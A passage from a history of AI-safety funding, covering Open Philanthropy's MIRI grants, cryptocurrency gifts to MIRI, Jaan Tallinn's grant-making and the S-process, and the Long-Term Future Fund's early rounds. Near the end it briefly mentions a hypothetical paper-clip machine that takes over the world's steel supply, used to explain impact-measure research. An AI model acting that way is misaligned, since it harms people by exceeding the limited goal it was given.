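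| 2019 | $2,112,500 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgement, with the earlier arguments largely unchanged |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years | The committee's judgement again, with part of the money from another donor |

Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers, along with outside academics, read MIRI's technical papers, which mostly dealt with idealised reasoning and had little connection to the deep-learning systems then making progress. Most reviewers were unimpressed, but Open Philanthropy thought its assessment was uncertain. MIRI had worked on the problem for years while hardly anyone else did, and it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge the results. MIRI had also drawn technical people into the field. Ordinary research funders were unlikely to support such unusual work, so if it was valuable, a grant to MIRI would make more difference than one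 to a university.

The 2016 grant to MIRI was one-sixtieth of what OpenAI received a few months later, and one commenter on Hoffman's post interpreted the gap as a deliberate snub. Open Philanthropy's explanation was less hostile, but it did worry about what the size of a grant would signal to others, and it shared Hoffman's view that a grant could work as a public endorsement. One reason it gave for increasing its support in 2017 was that it had since made several other AI grants, so a larger sum would no longer look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

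The other reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and thought highly of it. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical about MIRI's work as a whole, but it now had a better argument that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Under hits-based giving, one enthusiastic expert can outweigh several lukewarm ones, because a high average rating matters less than some chance of a great success. The danger is that a funder can eventually find one impressive expert who admires almost any unusual project.

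MIRI became harder to assess in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, in case the results helped people build dangerous systems. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy made a grant on top of the yearly instalments from 2017, which raised its annual contribution to about $2.3 million. Its 2020 grant averaged $3.9 million a year and was then the largest MIRI had received, though $1.46 million of the total came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that its new line of research had gone much less well than it had hoped and that it was looking for other plans.

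This outcome shows how little Open Philanthropy's published reasons would help a smaller donor decide, though it does not prove that the grants were a mistake, because most hits-based grants are expected to fail. In 2016 Open Philanthropy explained its objections at length and gave little money, but by 2020 it was giving more than seven times as much each year and explaining much less.

### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

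Open Philanthropy set up the Committee for Effective Altruism Support to decide how much to give certain organisations within the movement. Its members knew that community well. The committee set the amounts of the last two grants to MIRI and the 2019 grants to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The members judged how much each organisation should receive, and Open Philanthropy combined their judgements into one figure. This method suited a question on which nobody had decisive evidence. A single programme officer may like or dislike an institute for personal reasons, but several people's errors partly cancel out if they are independent. Members of a small movement often read the same essays and hear the same gossip, and they may know the grantees personally, so combining their views removes less error than it would among strangers.

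It also produces a number without requiring the advisers to agree on the reasons for it. Suppose four advisers think an institute should get nothing, $1 million, $2 million and $9 million. The mean is $3 million, which none of them proposed. The median is $1.5 million, because it gives less weight to the most enthusiastic adviser. The choice between mean and median therefore matters a good deal for organisations like MIRI, about which advisers disagree widely.

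In its write-ups of the grants, Open Philanthropy published the total and the length of support, and explained that the committee had set the figure. For MIRI, it added that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. It did not publish individual members' figures or arguments, which let members speak more frankly, especially about friends and former colleagues. But outside donors could not tell whether an increase reflected broad agreement or one very optimistic adviser, and rejected or disappointed organisations learned little about what to improve.

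### Why it did not want to pay for everything

Open Philanthropy said when explaining its OpenAI grant that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of the funding at OpenAI, which had substantial money from elsewhere, but less comfortable with its share at other organisations working on AI risk.

An institute with one dominant funder risks losing its budget. It may also start to choose projects that the funder likes, and it has fewer other donors who might notice problems the funder has missed.

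A limit on Open Philanthropy's share of the funding works like a conditional match. If other donors give *R* and Open Philanthropy will supply no more than a fraction *s* of the total, its grant can be at most *sR*/(1 − *s*). With a limit of one half, another $100,000 from other donors lets it add up to $100,000. With a limit of four-fifths, the same gift would let it add up to $400,000. This gives small donors a reason to contribute if Open Philanthropy wants to give more than the limit allows.

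But a strict limit also favours organisations that already have rich supporters. If Open Philanthropy could provide no more than half of a budget, an institute that raised $500,000 elsewhere could receive at most another $500,000, however good its work, while a laboratory with Musk's backing could easily accept $10 million a year. The rule would most restrict the most neglected projects, even though Open Philanthropy's own criteria included neglectedness.

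Open Philanthropy was reluctant to provide most of a grantee's budget, but it made exceptions. It provided nearly all of CSET's initial budget. A new centre cannot show that it has other donors before it exists, and Matheny could not have recruited experienced officials with only half a budget promised. The exception was reasonable, but it left one foundation supporting a policy centre, several university groups and much of the independent work on AI risk at the same time.

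## 2016 to 2020: individual donors, cryptocurrency gains and Jaan Tallinn's grants

Open Philanthropy did not want to supply most of any institute's budget, so the institutes it supported needed other donors. In 2017, rising cryptocurrency prices made some of those donors much richer. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, rose from about $1,000 in January to nearly $20,000 in mid-December. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, started the year at about $8 and ended it above $700. Both had attracted programmers interested in speculative technology, who were more likely than most people to have heard of MIRI.

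American tax law gave donors with cryptocurrency gains a reason to give their coins directly to charity. A donor who sold $1 million of ether that had cost her $10,000 would owe around $200,000 in federal tax on the gain. If she gave the ether to a charity instead, nobody would owe that tax, and within certain limits she could deduct the full $1 million from her taxable income.

### MIRI's windfall

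In May 2017 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether. MIRI's public appeal that December raised $2,504,625 from 358 people and organisations, twice the highest of its three targets, with 66 per cent given in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) names the largest donors. Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, gave $763,970 in ether near the end of the month. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 and Marius van Voorden gave $59,251, and MIRI's newsletter described both men as bitcoin investors (MIRI, 2018). Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, matched other people's gifts up to $300,000, a limit that supporters reached within two weeks. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new charity that Jaan Tallinn was funding, gave $100,000.

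Those five sources supplied nearly two-thirds of the total. The 75 donors who gave between $500 and $5,000 together contributed $113,556, about a seventh of Buterin's gift.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports income of $5.85 million for the year, more than two and a half times the 2016 figure, with about 42 per cent of it in cryptocurrency. MIRI had received a large cryptocurrency gift once before, in 2013, when a single gift of Ripple from the programmer Jed McCaleb made up a third of its donations.

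MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, up from slightly under $2.1 million in 2017 and more than the roughly $2.8 million it had expected to spend. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the extra money went mostly on recruitment, including eight workshops for programmers and better pay for nine research interns. About $300,000 went on securing and renovating a larger office in Berkeley, and some staff whose salaries were well below market rates got a rise. MIRI had set out to add ten researchers by the end of 2019 and had hired three when it published the review. It was taking on recurring costs, such as salaries and rent, partly because of gains in ether that might not recur. Its 2018 income of $5.1 million was still well above its spending, thanks partly to $1.02 million from a second anonymous ether investor, who lived in Canada.

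### Why the next two appeals raised less

| December appeal | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | at least 259 |
| Highest target | $1.25 million | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| In cryptocurrency | about $1.65 million | about $57,000 | – |
| In other forms | about $850,000 | about $895,000 | – |

The fall in MIRI's fundraising between 2017 and 2018 was entirely due to a drop in cryptocurrency gifts. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) puts cryptocurrency at only about 6 per cent of the 2018 appeal. Gifts in other forms rose slightly, as MIRI's ordinary supporters kept giving.

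The fall in 2019 needs a different explanation, because MIRI no longer had much cryptocurrency income to lose. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible causes without ranking them. Some donors were waiting for a better ether price. Others disliked MIRI's policy of keeping research private, or felt unable to judge work they couldn't read. A change in American tax law had led some people to alter the size and timing of their gifts, and some may have thought that MIRI had grown large enough to need extra money less. MIRI had also encouraged supporters to give early, which may have brought some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018. Some people who had been "earning to give" (taking well-paid jobs in order to donate) had left those jobs to work on the problems directly. The amount an appeal raised usually depended on one to four large donors, many of whom gave only once or irregularly,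 and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

MIRI's remaining suggestion, that it had fewer matching schemes, probably deserves more weight than the others. Matched money made up about 37 per cent of the 2018 appeal, or roughly $352,000, and the total fell by $351,000 the following year. The similarity of the two figures is partly a coincidence, since MIRI still received some matching funds in 2019. But the poker players' scheme had provided $229,000 in 2018, and MIRI took part in only one of the three big outside schemes in 2019.

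Each year, on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, Facebook matched donations until its money ran out, which took 86 seconds in 2017, about 16 seconds in 2018 and 14 seconds in 2019. MIRI's supporters set alarms and practised beforehand. In 2019 they got $45,915 of their gifts matched, and MIRI received a fifth of its appeal's total within one minute. Unlike some matches, Facebook's gave MIRI money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, in this case to charities whose supporters were slower to donate.

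In the third scheme of 2018, WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, divided a matching fund among 18 charities using a formula devised by Buterin and the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. The basic formula takes the square root of each gift to a charity, adds the roots and squares the sum. One gift of $100 therefore scores 100, while a hundred gifts of $1 score 10,000. If all the gifts to a charity are equal, its score is the number of gifts multiplied by their total value. MIRI received 64 donations worth about 148 ether, and the runner-up received 22 worth about 24. On that simplifying assumption, MIRI's score was about 18 times as high, though it had raised only about six times as much. MIRI took over 91 per cent of the matching fund. The whole campaign brought MIRI only a little over $31,000, but the formula rewarded it for having a broad base of supporters, which a Less Wrong reader had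 once looked for in the institute's tax filings and not found.

Some of the donors who were waiting for better prices did give again. In May 2021 the anonymous donor from 2017 gave MIRI cryptocurrency that it sold for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). That was about 26 times what the 2019 appeal had raised. The donor allowed MIRI to spend only $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years, with the remaining $5.6 million or so available in 2025. This restriction made a volatile gift close to a steady grant, unlike the 2017 windfall.

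### Ben Delo and the British advisers

Ben Delo, a British programmer, made his money from fees on his exchange, BitMEX, where people bet on cryptocurrency prices. He earned these fees whether prices went up or down. In 2019 he signed the Giving Pledge, with the long-run future as his main interest, and later that year he agreed to help fund Open Philanthropy's grants. He provided 19 per cent of its 2020 grant to MIRI.

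Giving through Open Philanthropy saved Delo the work of finding and judging projects. But a donor who relies on another funder's judgment gives grantees less protection against losing their funding than he appears to. MIRI's 2020 grant came from two fortunes, but Open Philanthropy made the decision for both, so if it had lost confidence in MIRI, MIRI would probably have lost both sources of money. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Delo and his partners with failing to maintain proper anti-money-laundering controls at BitMEX. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received probation, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

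Other newly rich donors in Britain could turn to advisory groups. Founders Pledge, which started in London in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to promise a share of the proceeds when they sell their companies, and advises them on where to give it. These promises may take years to produce any money, and they are worth nothing if the company fails. Effective Giving UK, which became Longview Philanthropy in 2020, worked with a smaller number of very wealthy people and concentrated on the long-term future. Both groups suited wealthy people who wanted to do good but had no time to learn how MIRI differed from a university institute.

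The advisers needed funding themselves, because they did not charge their clients. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge* records a general support grant of $1.5 million in December 2020, under its programme for building up work on global catastrophic risks. Tallinn's money later helped to support Longview. These grants were sensible if each dollar spent on advice led to several dollars of giving. They also meant that a donor seeking an independent opinion might get it from advisers paid partly by the same large funders. This matters even when an adviser is honest, if he reads the same reports and knows the same people as the foundation's staff.

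### Donor lotteries

Small donors had no advisers, and it made little sense for most of them to evaluate organisations themselves. Someone with $5,000 to give might need a hundred hours to compare a dozen organisations properly, and the donation would pay for only a few weeks of one researcher's time.

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano organised the movement's first donor lottery at the end of 2016, and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran later ones. If 20 people with $5,000 each spent 100 hours researching where to give, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. If they pooled the money and drew a winner to allocate it, only the winner would need to do the research. She would also have reason to work harder than she would have for $5,000, and could make grants big enough for an organisation to hire someone.

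A donor who puts $5,000 into the lottery directs $5,000 on average, the same amount he would have directed alone, whatever the other participants' judgement. Foolish donors therefore gain no expected influence by entering, though people new to the idea often worry that the money might go to one. A better objection is that the lottery swaps a certain small gift for an unlikely large one, which is a bad swap for a donor whose favourite project needs only $5,000. It is also hard to feel generous after losing, which may matter to people who give partly because they enjoy it.

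In January 2018 Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley, won a $100,000 lottery. He focused on small organisations that the large funders had less reason to examine, and gave most of the money to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). ALLFED studies how people could produce food if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a huge volcanic eruption blocked much of the sunlight, a question the older nuclear foundations had largely ignored. The grant was a good use of a lottery win because no foundation would assign staff to ALLFED for long, and a donor with $5,000 could not have done much for it. Gleave later co-founded FAR AI, a safety research organisation that went on to receive funding from Tallinn.

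### Tallinn and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Tallinn, who had begun by matching gifts to MIRI, gave about $5 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in December 2017. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and was now at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre, had founded BERI that year.

Tallinn lived in Estonia but gave mostly in America. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he attributed this partly to habit. When he first became interested in AI safety, he explained, nearly everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco, apart from a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute, so he found collaborators in those places.

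BERI provided free help to university groups working on existential risk and gave away Tallinn's money. It offered the help because universities move slowly. A research group that needs a programmer for six months may wait nearly as long for permission to hire one, whereas a small charity can employ the programmer and lend them to the group. This help became more useful to the Future of Humanity Institute after its faculty froze its hiring in 2020. Early in 2021 Tallinn contributed $478,000 to BERI's collaboration with the institute, and the faculty had no say over how BERI spent it.

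BERI made grants to both organisations and individuals. It gave MIRI $200,000 in 2017 and held a competition for individuals in the autumn of 2018. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and about $5 million from other funders by July 2022.

Tallinn also funded work on AI problems more ordinary than extinction, such as biased algorithms and threats to privacy. Fortune (2020) found from company filings that he had given the London company Faculty AI 350 ether, then worth about $434,000, in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins, worth about $316,000, in March 2020 for a programme on these problems. He had also been an early investor in the company.

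In 2019 BERI announced that it would stop using Tallinn's money to make grants to organisations and leave that work to others. Critch oversaw the handover. BERI then made a last large grant, of about $2 million, to start the separate Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and arranges for people to assess them, but donors usually pay the grants themselves. At first it could support only charities, so individuals who wanted money had to find a charity willing to receive it for them. This left a gap in funding for individuals, because it was unclear whether BERI would hold another competition for them.

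In the last quarter of 2019 the fund made 14 grants worth $920,000, slightly less than the $1 million to $2 million it had planned. The Center for Applied Rationality got $150,000, and AI Impacts, a forecasting project that had once relied on a part-time researcher, got $70,000. The largest grant, $160,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute, which studied ageing, and another $100,000 went to Optimizing Awakening and Kindness. Neither of these two has an obvious connection with human extinction, though both could fall under the "flourishing" in the fund's name. When a reader later asked about the longevity grant, Tallinn replied in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that he had always thought extending human lives less important than extending the life of civilisation.

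From 2020, Tallinn and McCaleb, who had donated Ripple to MIRI, took part in the fund's rounds as separate funders. In that year's first round, MIRI received $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from McCaleb and $20,000 from the fund's own account. The two men could see the same assessments and agree how to split the cost, which largely avoids the problem of each waiting for the other to pay.

### How the S-process works

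Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who ran the Less Wrong website, devised the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for choosing grants, which they called the S-process (S for simulation). In an ordinary round, the funders agree on six advisers, called recommenders. Each adviser reads applications and estimates the marginal value of money to each applicant, meaning the good that one more dollar would do given what the applicant already has. This value normally falls as the applicant receives more. An adviser enters the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and can also change the shape of the curve in between.

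The advisers then discuss the applicants and revise their numbers. Each funder follows the discussion and draws similar curves to show how much he values letting each adviser direct his money. A program hands out the funder's budget in small steps. At each step, the money goes to the adviser the funder values most at that point, and she passes it to the applicant she values most.

In an invented example, a funder has $240,000 and two advisers, Ruth and Omar, and every curve is a straight line.

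| Applicant | Ruth's value for the first dollar | Falls to zero at | Omar's value for the first dollar | Falls to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 10 | $200,000 | 0 | – |
| Biosecurity group | 6 | $120,000 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Forecasting project | 0 | – | 10 | $100,000 |

The funder trusts Ruth slightly more than Omar. He assigns a value of 10 to her first dollar, falling to zero at $400,000, and a value of 8 to Omar's first dollar, falling to zero at $320,000.

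1. The first $80,000 goes to Ruth. By then the funder's value for giving her more has dropped from 10 to 8, level with Omar's.
2. The remaining $160,000 goes to the two of them equally, because their curves now fall at the same rate. Ruth ends with $160,000 to direct and Omar with $80,000.
3. Ruth gives her first $80,000 to the laboratory, which brings its value down from 10 to 6, the same as the biosecurity group's. She splits the other $80,000 between them.
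4. Omar gives everything to the forecasting project. Even after $80,000 he values another dollar there at 2, and he never puts the biosecurity group above 1.

The program therefore recommends $120,000 for the laboratory, $80,000 for the forecasting project and $40,000 for the biosecurity group. The funder reviews these amounts and may change them. He might notice, for instance, that the laboratory can't hire anybody for less than $150,000. He can also change his curve for Omar and rerun the simulation to see who would gain.

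### Strengths and objections

Ruth and Omar agree about almost nothing in this example, but they never had to compromise. If the fund had required both of them to approve a grant, only the biosecurity group could have received anything, and it was nobody's favourite. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process deliberately favours, in general, projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2024, for example, three groups of advisers worked in parallel, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received $639,000 from one group and nothing from the other two.

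The process also gives no advantage to someone who inflates all their numbers by the same proportion. If Ruth doubled all of hers, the funder would still give her $160,000 and she would still divide it the same way. Open Philanthropy's committee combined its members' judgements into one figure, so a member who named large sums could sway the result more easily.

But relying on one adviser's enthusiasm is risky when a grant could do harm. Suppose Ruth thinks the forecasting project is dangerous and would score it at minus 10. Averaging her score with Omar's would leave the project with nothing. Under the S-process it still gets its $80,000, because Omar likes it and the money is his to direct. The more advisers there are, the greater the chance that one of them overlooks a danger the rest can see. The fund lets advisers publicly disown a grant, and two of them disowned a 2024 grant of $119,000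 to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws. A funder can also refuse to pay. In the 2024 round the fund added an artificial adviser whose numbers were the average of everyone else's. The fund used those averages to allocate $1.69 million of the $19.86 million total, and none of that $1.69 million went to MATS either.

An adviser can still gain by understating her interest in a group. If Ruth knows that Omar also admires the biosecurity group, she can rate it lower, leave him to fund it and spend more on her laboratory. This is the giver's dilemma that GiveWell described in 2014, but within a single fund. The arithmetic doesn't prevent this, but discussion makes it awkward because the others hear what she really thinks of the group.

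The advisers' numbers are guesses. Estimating the point at which more money would stop being useful to a laboratory is even harder than deciding whether it deserves a grant, and an adviser with a few weeks and a long list of applicants can hardly do this carefully for all of them. The fund also makes "speculation grants", which give an applicant some money before the round is over. If the advisers later recommend less, the applicant keeps the larger sum. In 2024 the advisers recommended a total of $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that had already received a speculation grant of $480,000. One of those figures must have been badly wrong, unless circumstances had changed a great deal in between.

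Outsiders may be more troubled by how closely connected the people involved were than by the mathematics. Two of the three men who devised the S-process later worked on projects that it funded. In the first half of 2021 Tallinn gave $898,000 through the fund for Critch's research at Berkeley and $1,055,000 for Less Wrong. The fund publicly lists these grants, and its advisers change from round to round. Tallinn was also spending his own money and presumably knew whom he was supporting. Still, an applicant who had never met any of them might doubt that he was competing on equal terms. If he was turned down, he would also have had trouble learning why, since the fund publishes the amounts it grants but lets each adviser decide whether to share their reasoning.

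### Tallinn's pledge and the price of ether

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn publicly committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least $2 million or 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price, whichever was greater. The ether-based amount is greater when that price is above $100.

Ether fell to around $100 in the March 2020 panic over Covid-19, so Tallinn's commitment for that year was close to the $2 million minimum, but he gave $4.3 million.

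| Year | Lowest price of ether | Commitment | Tallinn's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | 20,000 × $718.11 = $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | 20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million | $51 million |

About $1.9 million of the 2021 total went to organisations that would pass it on to others. Tallinn pointed out in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that he would have kept his promise even without counting this money.

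Using the year's lowest price made the promise easy to keep. Ether traded above $4,000 for part of 2021, when 20,000 ether would have fetched more than $80 million. A pledge based on the highest price could have ruined a donor who had not sold at the peak. The formula was less helpful for recipients, because the lowest price is only certain once the year is over. In January they could know only that the commitment would be at least $2 million and no more than 20,000 times the lowest price so far. That was little help to a charity that wanted to offer someone a three-year contract. Tallinn gave more than he had promised in each of these years, which helped, but the amount still followed the market.

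The growth also strained the S-process. In his 2021 overview, Tallinn said the S-process could not handle so much money by itself. He gave this as the reason for a large charitable project that was not in that year's figures and that he expected to report later if the ether price held up. A donor's fortune can grow faster than the number of good advisers available to him. ALLFED received $10,000 in the fund's last round of 2019 and $979,000 in its second round of 2021. Most of that increase probably reflects how much money was available, since ALLFED's work is unlikely to have become a hundred times as promising in two years.

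According to a copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki, its yearly totals rose from $2 million in 2019 to $20 million in 2021 and $41 million in 2024, and together came to about $152 million by early 2026. The fund had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but the final figure was $63.64 million, about 32 times its 2019 total.

Tallinn is no longer the only funder. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, is a co-funder of more than half of the grants in the 2026 round. An institute that Moskovitz's foundation turned down might once have gone to Tallinn instead, but now both men fund the same round. The two sources of money may still differ, since different advisers choose the grants. These advisers directed about $3 million of Moskovitz's money to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Less Wrong, and $480,000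 to PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

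## 2017 to 2019: the Long-Term Future Fund

In February 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism opened the Long-Term Future Fund, with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy as its sole manager. The fund gave another option to donors with a few thousand dollars, who could not assemble a panel of advisers as Tallinn did and might not want to enter a lottery that could let a stranger decide how to spend their money.

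### What donors expected

On the fund's web page, the Centre told donors that their money would support organisations working to improve humanity's long-term prospects, probably by reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. It listed some organisations Beckstead had supported before, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center for Applied Rationality. It also gave two reasons not to donate. The first was that Beckstead had a record of backing new organisations and was likely to continue, which might not suit donors who preferred established ones. The second was that Open Philanthropy might fund many of the projects he liked anyway.

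Beckstead was an obvious choice because his job was to work out which organisations in the field could use more money, he had well-informed colleagues to argue with, and the members of the EA Giving Group already relied on his judgement. Having a sole manager also avoids the work of arranging meetings and settling disagreements. But Beckstead also managed the Centre's movement-building fund, and he had to fit both around a job in which he recommended much larger grants.

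### One grant in eighteen months

By July 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund had made one grant, of $14,838, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The fund held about $350,000 when Henry Stanley, a member of the movement, complained on the movement's forum about the delay in making grants, and more than $1 million a few months later, partly because donors had given cryptocurrency. By contrast, in the spring of 2018 Elie Hassenfeld paid out $1.5 million from the global health fund and Lewis Bollard $750,000 from the animal welfare fund.

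Stanley pointed out that the money was held in cash and earned no interest, and that donors had no timetable for its use. Organisations in the movement had said they valued a donation received in a year's time at 12 per cent less than one received immediately. At that rate, holding $1 million for a year costs the eventual recipients $120,000, about eight times the fund's only grant. In July another critic urged people to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until the Centre changed how it ran them.

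Beckstead had given his reasons that April. He lacked the time to vet small new projects and thought it dangerous to fund them without vetting. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm a poor project could do by representing an important idea badly, or by carrying on after failing and keeping a better project from taking its place. He therefore planned to support organisations he already knew, about once a year. He also said he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, so he had given that work priority.

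That exposed a flaw in the Centre's choice of a manager from Open Philanthropy. The fund got only the projects that his employer would not or could not support. These were mostly small and unfamiliar, so they took the most time to check. He knew well which projects lacked funding but had little reason to spend his time on them.

He spent the balance that summer. MIRI received $488,994, and across his two funds more than $1 million went to just five organisations: MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours, Founders Pledge and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a brief explanation, he suggested, among other things, that the recipients might use the money for childcare or better computers to get more done, and one anonymous donor wondered whether it was a joke.

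The grants may well have been good, but someone who gave to the fund in early 2017 had waited over a year for Beckstead to choose MIRI, which she could have chosen herself right away. Beckstead later regretted some of the wording on the web page, and thought the Centre should have written that he "may" fund new organisations, not that he was likely to. He had expected to find more new groups worth supporting, and had not expected Open Philanthropy's grants to the established ones to grow so fast.

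### EA Grants

Beckstead referred people with small projects to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and to EA Grants, a programme through which the Centre paid individuals and new groups. EA Grants was not accepting applications at the time, and in July the Centre still gave no date for reopening it. So for several months, the fund had a large unspent balance but was sending applicants to a closed programme.

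EA Grants paid for useful work when it was operating. It supported John Salvatier, who was trying to find better ways for experts in one field to pass their skills to people in another. It also gave a half-time salary to Jacob Lagerros, who was building a private forecasting platform for AI safety researchers, while the Berkeley initiative covered his expenses. Lagerros then left a master's degree to work on the platform full-time, but ran into administrative problems with his existing funders and had to ask the Long-Term Future Fund for $27,000 to cover food, rent and travel. None of the three funders doubted that the project deserved support.

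The Centre later acknowledged that it had been slow to answer applicants and pay grantees, and it closed the programme instead of holding regular open rounds. By then the Long-Term Future Fund served much the same purpose.

### The committee

In late 2018 the Centre replaced Beckstead with a committee of five unpaid volunteers: Matt Fallshaw, a businessman whose company had helped to run Less Wrong in its early years; Matt Wage, a donor living in Hong Kong; Alex Zhu, who had co-founded a software company; Helen Toner, who would later join OpenAI's board; and Oliver Habryka, who ran the new version of Less Wrong. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, along with Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation. According to Habryka, the Centre deliberately picked people with different networks, and he was the only one who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

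The committee made a few grants that November and then invited applications for a larger round. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reported that the application form had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, so the managers reopened it for two more weeks. The donation equalled more than three-quarters of the total they later recommended in grants. About 100 people and groups applied.

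In the discussion below the report, Habryka described how the committee voted. Each member scored each application from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The committee then held several video calls to discuss every application that at least one member thought was good. It also contacted referees and revised the scores. Some members disliked the result, because the highest totals tended to go to projects that everyone considered vaguely worthwhile but nobody was excited about.

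Halfway through, the committee tried a different method. Each member proposed how to spend 15 per cent of the budget, and the fund would generally make those grants unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also proposed how to spend a further 45 per cent, and the committee added grants from those proposals until the money ran out. With a budget of $923,150, a member's 15 per cent share came to about $138,000, enough for four or five typical grants. Like the S-process, this favoured projects with one enthusiastic backer, but with the important difference that a member who saw a danger could veto the grant. The new method changed the final list only slightly, adding one grant and removing another.

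The committee could only recommend grants. As the fund's legal host, the Centre checked that each one fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment. Habryka estimated that this work cost about $2,000 a grant, assuming that one and a half people handled fewer than 100 grants a year and that each could have earned $150,000 elsewhere. This cost was his main reason for the fund's minimum grant of $10,000. A reader objected that the minimum made little sense even if the estimate was right. The reader argued that a $5,000 grant that does $50,000 worth of good is worth making despite $2,000 of paperwork, and that a fixed minimum encourages people to ask for more than they need.

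### The 2019 rounds

| Round | Recommended or announced | Recipients | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $923,150 | 23 | $875,150 to 21 |
| August | $415,697 | 13 | $415,697 to 13 |
| November | about $466,000 | 13 | – |

These sums were tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's, but they went to people Open Philanthropy rarely considered. In April the median grant was $30,000, and 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, were for individuals or small projects. They included a biosecurity meeting for Californian biologists, a community centre for rationalists in Moscow and Robert Miles's online videos about AI safety. The forecasting website Metaculus asked for $150,000 and got $70,000, because Habryka doubted it would succeed without someone running it full-time.

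The other three recommendations were for established organisations. The Center for Applied Rationality received the most, $150,000, although Habryka was worried about it. Most of its founding staff had left, and he thought the remaining staff had lost interest in its introductory workshops, which he considered its most valuable work. It had also cancelled its autumn fundraising appeal after mishandling a community dispute, and without a grant it might have had to lay off staff. Habryka wanted to keep it going until he understood it better. One reader asked whether an unrestricted grant would let it continue as before. Habryka answered that an outsider who attaches conditions often doesn't know which changes are feasible, and gives the organisation a reason to do the minimum and hide its problems.

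Ought, a non-profit testing ideas for safe AI, got $50,000, partly to widen its small base of funders. MIRI also got $50,000, about a tenth of what Beckstead had given it the previous summer, even though Habryka thought more highly of MIRI than of almost anyone else in the field. He was unsure whether so small a grant was right. Donors usually look for organisations with room for more funding, but if the best organisations are many times better than average because of things that money doesn't change, such as their staff and their choice of problem, an extra dollar may do more good at a well-funded MIRI than at a mediocre project with little money.

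But a donor has to be able to tell which organisations are the best, and Habryka wasn't confident that he could. Funding many groups also lets a donor learn about all of them, and a sudden surplus can lead an organisation to hire too quickly. In practice, MIRI's finances were the deciding factor, because the fund's money made more difference to people who had no other funder.

The August round had a similar mix. The largest grant recorded in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) was $75,080 to Jess Whittlestone, for research on how near-term and long-term AI policy are connected. HIPE, a volunteer group that helped British civil servants do more good in their careers, got $60,000 towards its first full-time employee, who would have a desk in the Cabinet Office. Sören Mindermann got $36,982 to supplement his £15,000-a-year doctoral stipend at Oxford. He had been saving money on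 food, healthcare and travel in ways that reduced his working time, and Habryka understood that the university's rules prevented the Future of Humanity Institute from topping up his income.

Habryka roughly estimated that the August grants were about 25 per cent less cost-effective than the April ones. He explained that he had many ideas for projects he would have preferred, but the committee could only choose from the people who applied. He supported Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's fiction about existential risk partly because nobody else had offered to write any. Many grants went to the only applicant in a promising area, so a grant did not necessarily mean the managers thought the plan was excellent.

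### Alex Turner's doctorate

Alex Turner was in the third year of a computer science doctorate, which he paid for by teaching. He asked for money so he could spend that time on AI safety instead. He was working on impact measures, which are ways to make a machine avoid large side effects. For example, a powerful machine told to make paper clips should make a few thousand and stop, without taking over the world's steel supply.

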